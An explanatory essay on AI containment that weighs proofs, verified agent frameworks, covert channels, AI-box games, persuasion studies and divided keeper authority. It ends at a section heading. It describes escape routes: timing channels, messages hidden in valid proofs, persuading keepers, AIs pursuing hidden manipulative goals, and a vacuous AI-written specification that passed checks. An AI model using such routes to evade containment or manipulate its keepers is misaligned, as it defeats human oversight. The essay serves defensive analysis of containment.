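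"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" responds to the objection that its argument is about arbitrary programs rather than superintelligence. It assumes that a superintelligence can run any program, so predicting what it will do would require predicting arbitrary programs. The paper also considers formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It rejects this method for superintelligence because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, and problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change do not allow such restrictions.

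CSER replied that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for the ones they carry out.

The defence is stronger here than the reply allows. If a fixed program accepts other programs as input and runs them, no procedure can decide for every input whether harm will follow. AI agents now routinely write and run new programs, and an AI that could not would be much less useful. CSER also conceded that AI programs may be too complex to predict in practice, even if nothing rules out prediction in principle. Predicting a superintelligence may well be hopeless, but a container can work without any prediction of what the AI inside will do.

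### A checker that can answer "not shown safe"

The contradiction in the proof arises because Harm must give a definite and correct answer about every program. Suppose developers instead use a more cautious checker that answers only "shown safe" or "not shown safe". It must never approve a harmful program, but it may reject harmless ones. When it examines HaltHarm and finds no proof that T runs forever, it answers "not shown safe". This answer doesn't show whether T stops, so the checker has not solved the halting problem and there is no contradiction.

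Programmers use cautious checkers every day. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code if it cannot establish that the code handles memory correctly. In the Linux operating system, the eBPF verifier examines small programs before they run in the most privileged part of the system and refuses any that it cannot show to be safe. Both reject some programs that would have worked, and a checker that rejected every program would be safe but useless.

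This also affects a concession in the 2021 paper, which allows that approximate solutions are possible but says that even in the best case there will be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. (The earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), has no such passage.) An error could mean approving a harmful machine or rejecting a harmless one. The theorem does not determine which kind a checker must make, and a cautious checker errs only by rejecting harmless machines.

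Developers can go further and not examine the AI at all. For example, a sealed computer's only output could be two wires, each either on or off, leading to a small circuit with four lamps. The circuit lights a different lamp for each of the four possible combinations, and anyone can check all four in a minute. Whatever runs inside the computer, including HaltHarm or something no human could understand, the output is one of the four lamps.

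The theorem still holds for the AI inside this box, as does the assumption that the AI can run any program, but neither affects the claim about the lamps. That claim is modest, though, because the circuit can't prevent harm if the keepers have agreed to release a virus when the red lamp lights.

### Moon and Varshney's guarantee about the boundary

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied the same idea to the software that AI agents use. To open a file or run a tool, an agent usually sends a request to a program called an agentic framework, which carries it out. Moon and Varshney prove that the framework will comply with a policy whatever the AI requests, but they prove nothing about the AI itself.

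In the proof, the AI is a procedure with unspecified internal workings that may return any action of a permitted type at any moment. A random number generator and a superintelligence trying to escape both fit this description, because each can only return one action after another. The AI's training, goals and intelligence do not appear in the proof.

This was tried on PocketFlow, a very small framework with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only within one folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. The agent may request any well-formed action, but the framework must refuse requests that break the policy.

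The main result, a soundness theorem, compares two descriptions of the framework. One is an abstract model of how it should behave at its boundary, and the other is a detailed model of how it works. The theorem has two conditions:

- The abstract model obeys the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
- The detailed model follows the abstract one. They start in matching states, and for every step the detailed model takes, the abstract model has a matching step in response to the same action. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

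If both conditions hold, the detailed model obeys the policy at every step, whatever the AI does. The two models match at the start and still match after each step, whichever action the AI chooses. Since the abstract model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, the detailed model does too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, confirmed this proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework.

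To apply what they prove about their models to a real system, Moon and Varshney need an assumption they call effect exclusivity, which is that every effect the agent can have on the outside must pass through the checked interface. If a bug gives the agent some other way to reach the computer's files, the theorem is still true but no longer protects anyone. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover flaws in the Python language that runs the framework, in the operating system or in the hardware, or covert channels such as timing. They mention a flaw in the core of Linux that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade, and recommend putting an ordinary sandbox around the verified framework.

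The theorem also doesn't cover the content of the AI's messages. A message that the policy permits may still be false or manipulative, and a keeper could do harm by acting on it.

The policy itself can also be wrong. Moon and Varshney used AI models to write most of the formal specifications. In one case, the agent's task did not fit the policy template, and an AI that could see the framework's code left the relevant record empty. The rule about the record's contents was therefore true only because there were no contents. The specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. When they withheld the code, the AI wrote a rule that did constrain something.

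Even so, the guarantee is unusual in that it does not get weaker as the AI gets smarter. Even if P1 is true, it makes no difference at this boundary. The guarantee's strength depends on how much the interface allows. With PocketFlow's four types of action, it excludes a great deal, but it would exclude almost nothing if one of those actions were "run any command on this computer".

### Lampson's confinement problem

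Effect exclusivity assumes that the developers know every route out of the container. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, explained why this is difficult. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem.

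Lampson wanted a solution that would work for an arbitrary program, but he did not propose to predict what the program would do. He treated confinement as a constraint that people impose on a program while it runs, rather than as a property of the program, so the halting problem is not an obstacle to his approach.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines a machine as contained if neither its output nor its way of computing that output leaks dangerous information. Two programs can give identical outputs while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer might read it. Rice's theorem covers only what programs compute, not how, so Fox argued that it leaves open whether a general test for containment exists. He still expected that none does, partly because some people playing the AI in the AI-box experiment have persuaded their keepers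 to release them. Those results are evidence about human keepers and hardly bear on whether a general test is possible.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage: the program writes something that another program can read, now or later.
- Legitimate channels: the program hides information in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels: the program signals through a side effect, such as how heavily it loads the computer.

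Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send a message reliably through even a faint, noisy covert channel, only more slowly. To confine a program completely, the designers have to list every channel and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in a system "of even moderate complexity". Designers can prove that they have blocked the channels on their list, but they usually can't prove that the list is complete. This supports the technical half of P2 far better than the impossibility proof does.

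Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into each channel the designers know about. The operating system would enforce the decision, for example by slowing the program down so that its speed reveals nothing. This can greatly reduce performance. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner commented on Lampson's note in 1975 and concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce it unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage but limit the amount.

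### The arithmetic of narrow channels

The unit for such a limit is the bit, a choice between two possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of messages a sender can choose from, so n bits select among 2^n messages:

| Bits | Possible messages | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A yes or no |
| 2 | 4 | One of the four lamps |
| 10 | 1,024 | One word from a small vocabulary |
| 20 | About a million | One person in a large city |
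| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | Any twelve-digit code |

If the box with four lamps lights one lamp a day, it releases 2 bits a day, or 730 bits a year, which is about 90 characters of ordinary text.

But if the AI can also choose the second at which the lamp lights, that choice carries another 16.4 bits, because a day has 86,400 seconds. The box then lets out 18.4 bits a day, more than nine times what its designers intended, even though the proof about the circuit is still valid. The designers can close this covert channel by having the circuit light a lamp at noon every day, with a default lamp if the AI has not chosen one.

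Limiting a covert channel's capacity protects large files much better than short secrets. An AI that takes up a terabyte of storage would need about 250,000 years to copy itself out at one bit per second, but it could send a twelve-digit code in 40 seconds. In either case, someone or something outside has to receive the message. Lampson's program had an owner waiting for the data, but a contained AI might not have a recipient.

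The number of bits does not measure harm, because a single bit can do great damage if it is the wrong answer to an important question.

### How much software people have verified

The classic achievement in formal verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few developers would verify anything if it took that much work.

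Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics of verification. He argued that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a proof checker, a small program that people have verified separately, will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. Developers who want a powerful AI to help verify a container should therefore be able to use its proof without trusting its intentions, provided they trust the checker and understand exactly what the proof establishes.

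In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries of reusable code. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A separate program called Rocq checked them. Claude also found and repaired bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes, according to the РБК-Украина news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

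The guarantees apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one family of processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Each guarantee covers only the properties and inputs it specifies, and holds only under its stated assumptions.

People have verified parts of the hardware as well. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022), a post on a Cambridge security blog, describes machine-checked proofs about the design of a processor with built-in memory protection. In lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025), the chip organisation announced a proof that one small processor core performs the memory operations in its specification, for any stream of instructions. The table sets these results side by side:

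| Part of the computer | What people have proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic framework | A model of PocketFlow respects its policy (Moon and Varshney) | Python, the operating system, hardware, timing |
| Libraries | 123 libraries have certain security properties (Anthropic) | Other properties, larger inputs, programs that do several things at once |
| Kernel | seL4 meets its specification | Hardware faults |
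| Processor core | CHERIoT-Ibex matches its specification (lowRISC) | The rest of the computer, defects in a manufactured chip |

These proofs cover separate systems, and combining them would not give one verified computer. None covers the specialised chips that run large AI models or the software that manages thousands of those chips at once.

AI is getting better at finding flaws in the parts of a system that nobody has verified. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested how well AI models could find cases where software breaks its own implicit rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one of 21 known bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of the increase, since the newer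 models could recall several of the older bugs without seeing any code. But the researchers also found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, a component meant to stop a chip from running unapproved software. They found others in the Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier. The impossibility proof doesn't rule out cautious checkers like these two, but both still contained ordinary mistakes.

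A proof can fail to match the program people run. Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which AI model wrote a reply, exists as a paper, a formal protocol and working code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that its developers do not promise that all three agree. Someone also has to write the specification, and Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. AI can help write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" ones for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. But a person still has to decide whether a specification requires the right behavior.

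All this makes P2 very plausible for a container that depends on a general-purpose computer having no flaws. It is less plausible for the box with four lamps, because the developers can assume that the AI has taken over the whole computer and need to verify only the circuit. They still have to use physics and inspection to make sure that nothing else gets out, for instance through the power supply or by radio. Nobody has proved that such a small container must have a technical flaw, though it may let out too little information to be useful.

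### Yampolskiy's case against permanent safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no guarantee of this sort can be enough. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for completely safe AI, and he described restricted environments and similar measures as temporary at best. He considered the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also handle the easier cases. He accepted that people can verify something as simple as a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

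Yampolskiy made the case again in an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down into premises. He compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it. An AI that modifies itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, so a guarantee about the original code no longer holds. His last premise was that a mistake that ended humanity would leave no chance to try again.

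A guarantee about the boundary avoids some of these difficulties, because the container can be simpler than the AI. An AI that rewrites itself still has to choose from the same actions, so Moon and Varshney's theorem covers it as long as it cannot rewrite the framework. The AI would need a channel to store code outside the container, and a channel limited to 2 bits a day would let it store very little.

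Even a flawless proof can't make containment certain, because it may rest on a false assumption about the hardware or the list of channels. The risk of failure also grows the longer the container has to last. A container with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and one with a yearly failure chance of one in ten thousand has about a 99% chance. But any fixed yearly chance of failure, however small, makes eventual failure certain if the container has to last forever.

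The container will also change over a century. Developers will replace worn parts, and someone will eventually want to add a fifth lamp. Each change needs a new check, and no proof about the present circuit can ensure that people will do it. Yampolskiy is therefore right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety in this way. Under stated assumptions, developers may be able to guarantee what a particular container lets out for as long as they keep it in the same condition, but they would still have to decide what to do when a lamp lights.

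## Whether the AI could persuade its keepers to release it

The human half of P2 concerns the keepers who watch the lamps, because a verified circuit gives no protection if a keeper agrees to rewire it. For a long time, the main evidence that an AI could persuade a keeper to do this came from a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. Researchers have since run large experiments on how well real AI systems persuade people, although the participants were not guarding anything.

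### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Yudkowsky argued with people who thought a sealed AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with its programmers. He said a superintelligence would persuade them to let it out. They answered that they could always say no and could not imagine any words that would change their minds, so he offered to play the AI himself.

Yudkowsky sets out the rules on his website. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, the game's word for a keeper. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by being illogical or breaking character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.

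Some of the rules make the AI player's task harder than a real AI's would be. The player cannot offer real money or make real threats, and does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. The player also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

Other rules make the AI player's task easier. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and cannot consult anyone. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has provided, or inspects its code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds. Yudkowsky's reason for this last rule is that a sufficiently advanced AI could manipulate the results, but real keepers would at least get to run the test.

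Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and say that they wouldn't have been convinced. One reader did react this way to a detailed account of a game that pinkgothic (2015) published in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, commenting that they would never do what the gatekeeper had done. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would persuade a real keeper.

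### The record of wins and losses

Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. By his original account, he would have paid them $10 and $20 if they had kept the AI in. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, he instead recalls that a gatekeeper bet $20, that he himself staked nothing, and that the gatekeeper paid after losing. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

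Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore report that he won many of these games but not all, and give no exact count.

Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the LessWrong forum, played the best-documented series of games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning as the AI against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won all his earlier games. SoundLogic lost $40, and a third person read the log and confirmed the result. Tuxedage had lost one earlier game as the AI and later lost two more, to Alexei and an anonymous gatekeeper. In a later note, Tuxedage reported another win and a total of three wins and three losses. That total seems to include a win as gatekeeper, which would leave two wins in five games as the AI.

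In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, Datawitch described losing to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours of typing from separate rooms.

| AI player | Games | AI released | What release cost the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Large sums, with offers in the thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, not all | Not stated |
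| Tuxedage, against SoundLogic | 1 | 1 | $40 |
| Tuxedage, against Alexei and an anonymous player | 2 | 0 | $750 |
| Tuxedage, two other games | 2 | 1 | Not stated |
| Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ra, against Datawitch | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

### What the games can show

The games show that one person can sometimes talk another into releasing a pretend AI, even when the other intended to refuse and expected to succeed. SoundLogic, who lost, had put the chance of losing at 1%, or 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. Alexei had put it at 2%. He won, but came close to losing more than once, and concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. Tuxedage, who played the AI, was no better at forecasting, and had put the chances of winning the two $750 games at 90% and 85%.

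It is hard to learn much more from these games. Yudkowsky won three of five, so even if those five were a random sample, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not random, because at first he played only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine giving in. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders as opponents. Players may also fail to report dull games. One commenter on Datawitch's account had won "predictably" as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had done so without telling anyone.

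A gatekeeper in these games also knows that nothing terrible will happen if the AI gets out. The AI won one of the five games in the table where release cost the gatekeeper hundreds or thousands of dollars, and four of the five where it cost $40 or less. This would fit with gatekeepers resisting harder when they have more to lose, but ten games between different players can't establish it. Another of Datawitch's commenters suspected that some gatekeepers give in because they want people to take AI safety more seriously, and offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 on their own ability to hold out against any human.

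The gatekeepers' wins are equally weak evidence that a container would hold. Those gatekeepers resisted a person for a few hours, while a superintelligence would be far better at persuasion and might have years. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One gatekeeper who let him out still favours boxing where it makes sense, so that game did not refute containment in general.

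### How persuasive AI systems are

The recent experiments used actual AI systems and far more people. They mostly tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

One weakness of comparing AI with human persuaders is that the humans may not be trying. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively even than humans who were paid for success. Over repeated interactions, however, people complied less once they found out that the AI was unreliable.

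A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) described a series of studies in which AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a further randomised experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also did better than the same canvassing firm at persuading people to give real money to charity.

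The largest effect on behaviour comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

An AI also seems able to persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. The people they misled rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more, than did those they talked out of a conspiracy theory. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is encouraging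 if a keeper has someone to provide them.

In the experiment closest to containment, reported in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or to give it access to all their personal files. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time. Some people would presumably have made the same choice anyway, so the AI's influence was probably smaller than that figure suggests. Giving the AI a short profile of the person's personality and knowledge made no significant difference, though 120 people are too few to rule one out.

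For half the participants, a second AI read the conversation and sent private warnings when it suspected manipulation. The persuader then achieved its hidden goal only 30.4% of the time. In the scenario about file access, the warnings reduced its success by 39 points. The second AI was an older and weaker model than the persuader, so in this case a defender did not need to match the persuader's ability. But the warnings also made people less willing to follow good advice, by 8.6 points on average.

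### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

These results are good evidence for the part of P1 that concerns persuasion. If the AI systems of 2026 can beat professional canvassers, it would be strange if a superintelligence could not. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a keeper would release the AI.

A keeper who releases an AI breaks a rule that an employer pays them to keep and may lose their job or worse, whereas someone who changes their mind about a policy after ten minutes of chat usually loses very little. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behaviour, so an AI's skill at changing opinions may not predict how well it can change what people do. Their own results on petitions and the charity experiment are better guides because they measured actions, although nobody had forbidden those participants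 to sign or donate.

The file-access scenario is a little closer to a keeper's situation because the participants were granting an AI a permission, but they had not been told to refuse. Wachowiak and colleagues also included honest AIs so that participants would be less likely to assume manipulation, whereas a keeper should assume it from the start.

Other differences favour the AI. The conversations in that study lasted 9 to 11 turns, and Datawitch points out that a real keeper would have to hold out for an eight-hour shift every day. If a lone keeper had an independent 1% chance of giving in each day, the chance of release within a year would be about 97%. An average effect across thousands of people is also a poor guide to how the most persuadable keeper would respond on their worst day.

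No experiment has yet measured how often an AI can get trained staff to break a containment rule. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a superintelligence could eventually persuade a keeper with sole power over the box, and P2 is very plausible for any container controlled by one person.

### Dividing authority among the keepers

Developers do not have to give one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI. That rule suits a test of whether a person can resist persuasion, but it would be a strange way to run a dangerous facility. Sandberg (2002) suggested a committee of gatekeepers in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, within days of the second game. Yudkowsky listed several versions with committees as possible future tests, but left others to run them.

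In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, Arenamontanus pointed out that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way, because they would have to convince a system instead of a person. Byzantine Laser thought layers of guards were the important part. A guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to get them past the guard at the front door, who has no interest in that prisoner and will want to know what is going on. Likewise, people who never talk to the AI could control its network links. A third participant noted that therapists talk to prisoners all the time but aren't given the keys.

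When someone made the same comparison with prisoners under Datawitch's account, a hospital worker recalled two alerts about prisoners who had escaped from their escorts during medical treatment. They had found a weak point in the system and had not needed to persuade anyone, so their escapes illustrate the technical half of P2.

Whether a group is safer than a single keeper depends on whether release needs every member's consent or only one member's action. Suppose each of five keepers has a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance of release is one in 100,000. If any of them can open the box alone, it is 41%. In one of Yudkowsky's untested versions, the committee members have the right to free the AI only together, but each is able to do it alone, so the rule requiring joint consent offers little protection.

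There are other ways to avoid depending on one person's judgement at one moment. A few weeks' delay between a decision and the release would give keepers time to change their minds, as SoundLogic later did. When readers asked whether he stood by his choice, he wrote that after a fair bit of thought he did not, although it had been more than a momentary lapse. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) adds that very few people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so developers can screen and train them far more carefully than a company can train its whole staff.

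P3 requires the AI to overcome all this before anyone stops it. A single successful conversation is enough if there is only one keeper, but with five, the AI may have to approach people who will report the attempt. A failed attempt also gives the keepers a reason to shut it down.

### How a group of keepers can fail together

The one-in-100,000 figure holds only if the keepers decide independently, and people who work together seldom do. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that something convinces all five at once. The chance of release is then at least 2%, or 2,000 times higher, and adding more keepers of the same kind will not reduce it below 2%.

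If the AI persuades one keeper, that keeper can make the case to the rest, even if the AI has no contact with them, and they will trust a colleague more than a machine they have orders to suspect. Separating the keepers would help, but keepers who can't discuss what they have seen are also worse at noticing that something is wrong.

Keepers may also get used to approving requests. A second signature protects the container only if the second person checks the request. After several hundred harmless requests, later keepers may sign because the first did, and the first may sign because four others could catch a mistake. Luuk's simulated approvals do not include this effect. People in the 2025 experiment became more resistant over time, but only after the AI had proved unreliable, a warning that keepers would not get from an AI that gave excellent advice for a year.

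The keepers may come to favour release for reasons of their own. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* mentions the risk that an employee deliberately frees an AI for ideological reasons. Others might feel sorry for it or decide that locking up a thinking being is wrong. One person in the forum discussion admitted to being a very poor candidate for keeper because they found it enormously improbable that a superintelligence would be malicious. Such views can spread through a team without the AI deceiving anyone, and they may be most common among the people who know the AI best. The owners may also want the AI released if it would earn more outside, whereas a prison does not usually profit when an inmate leaves.

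Developers can reduce some of these risks by giving a veto to outsiders who do not work with the AI and gain nothing from its release. Nobody knows whether that would be enough against a superintelligence, because even the human version of the game has no published results for a properly divided group. P2 is therefore less certain for such a container than for one with a single keeper, though it could easily still be true.

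A veto over release also protects only against requests that people recognise as attempts to get the AI released. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns that actions that free an AI can look harmless or unrelated, especially to people who do not understand what plugging something in will do. The keepers might refuse every proposal to open the box and still free the AI by following its instructions for building something none of them understands.

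## Whether a contained AI can be both safe and useful

An AI can cause harm in a factory or a hospital without leaving its container if its keepers follow its instructions. Under P2, every usable container has flaws, and the examples so far have been failures, such as a bug or a keeper who gives in. But if the output that makes a container usable is itself dangerous, the container is flawed even when everything works as intended.

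Owners want output, of course. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and a computer sealed in concrete meets only half of that definition. Critics of boxing argue that the two halves conflict:

- U1. A container with no channel to the outside is useless to its owners.
- U2. Any channel wide enough to make a superintelligence useful is wide enough for it to do serious harm.
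- U3. Therefore, no container for a superintelligence is both safe and useful.

U3 follows because a container with no channel is useless, by U1, and any channel is either too narrow to be useful or wide enough to allow harm. U3 differs from C1 because it could be true even if the AI never got out. Few people would dispute U1, so the argument depends on U2.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people might create superhuman AI safely by first building it inside a simulated world, where it could act freely while they watched from outside. They would connect it to the real world only if it turned out to be benign. Ideally nothing would leak out of the simulation, but Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting, an AI must have some effect on people, and at the very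 least they must observe it. Observing it lets information pass from its world into theirs, and what they see might persuade them to let it out.

Chalmers also worried about information leaking in. An AI that could read human texts could work out a lot about human psychology, so he thought its keepers should tell it nothing about people and avoid talking to it. That would rule out most of the uses people have in mind. The AI could hardly cure a human disease, for example, without information about the human body.

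This is a good argument for U1 but not for U2. Observing an AI always lets out information, but that information is not always harmful. Someone who watches the four lamps from the earlier example learns only which one is lit. Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds for early systems. He thought they were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body, although he expected that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world would succeed.

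### Alice's hands

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares defend U2 more directly on the If Anyone Builds It website. They imagine an AI that is allowed to talk only to one person, Alice, whose employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. If the technology is beyond what people could invent, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her.

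Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often mistake this objection for a claim about persuasion. Even if Alice were incorruptible and reported every suspicious remark, she would still be building something whose purpose she couldn't see. They compare her to someone inspecting a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick her. They add that any channel that lets the AI do what people want also lets it do what they don't want.

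However, Alice might not know how the AI found its answer, or she might not know what will happen if she acts on it. Only the second kind of ignorance is dangerous. If she can check what acting on the answer will do, it doesn't matter that she could never have found it herself, or that the AI would deceive her if it could. How far U2 is true therefore depends on how many useful outputs people can check without trusting the AI.

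### A proof that anyone can check

Checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one. A 3-SAT problem consists of a list of conditions, each of which specifies values for three yes-or-no variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to determine whether any set of values meets every condition. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 possible sets, far too many to try one by one. But if someone gives Alice a set that supposedly works, she can check it against each condition on the list.

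Computer scientists long assumed that 3-SAT was very hard. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time of at least 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI's proof that this is false. The proof gives a method whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

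2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The O stands for an unspecified constant multiple. As n grows, log log n divided by √(log n) shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for any positive c, however small.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the AI found the proof on October 16 and that the proof-checking language Lean confirmed it the next day. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow called the Exponential Time Hypothesis "toast", though he had not verified the proof himself. By then two other researchers had posted simpler versions to help people understand the argument.

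Nobody had to trust the AI for any of this because, as Kleppmann argued, a proof checker rejects bad proofs no matter who writes them. The result is also useful, since hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. U2 therefore does not hold for every channel.

People still have to understand the statement that Lean has checked. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that Lean proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that often only human experts can judge the formulation. In this case the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, although either bound refutes the hypothesis. When OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow, Lean again meant that no one had to take the company's word for the mathematics, but the published claim was narrower than the one OpenAI had announced, according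 to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The keepers of a contained AI could avoid some of these problems by writing the theorem themselves before the AI starts work.

A valid proof can also carry a hidden message, as in Lampson's legitimate channels, because there are usually many correct ways to prove a theorem and an AI could use its choice among them to encode one. The keepers could prevent this by running the checker on a separate machine behind the barrier and letting out only its verdict, which is a single bit. They would then learn that the theorem is true but not why. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, was already uneasy about how little people might learn from such results. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that he would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking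 behind it.

### A drug that takes years to test

Now suppose the AI proposes a new molecule to treat heart disease. Chemists can make it and confirm its structure, but they can't use a proof checker to find out what it will do in a human body. They have to test it on cells, then on animals and then on people, which usually takes years. Like a proof checker, a trial does not rely on the AI's honesty, because doctors can observe whether patients recover.

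But a trial covers only some patients for a limited time. If 3,000 people take the drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If ten million people took it, it could injure about 10,000 of them. A three-year trial also cannot detect an injury that first appears after ten years.

These limits apply to every new drug, but a hostile superintelligence, unlike most human chemists, might want its drug to pass the trials and hurt people afterwards. Its keepers would therefore need to run longer trials than usual and release the drug gradually, and they might accept only molecules whose action biologists can explain. If making the drug required a machine that nobody understood, the chemists would be in Alice's position, so they should insist on using equipment they already know.

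All this would waste much of what the AI could do. It might design thousands of drugs in the time that hospitals take to test one, and the keepers would reject some excellent ones for being too strange. But one good heart drug would still be very useful, and U2 is about whether a contained AI can be useful at all, even if it is less useful than a free one.

### Advice that nobody can test

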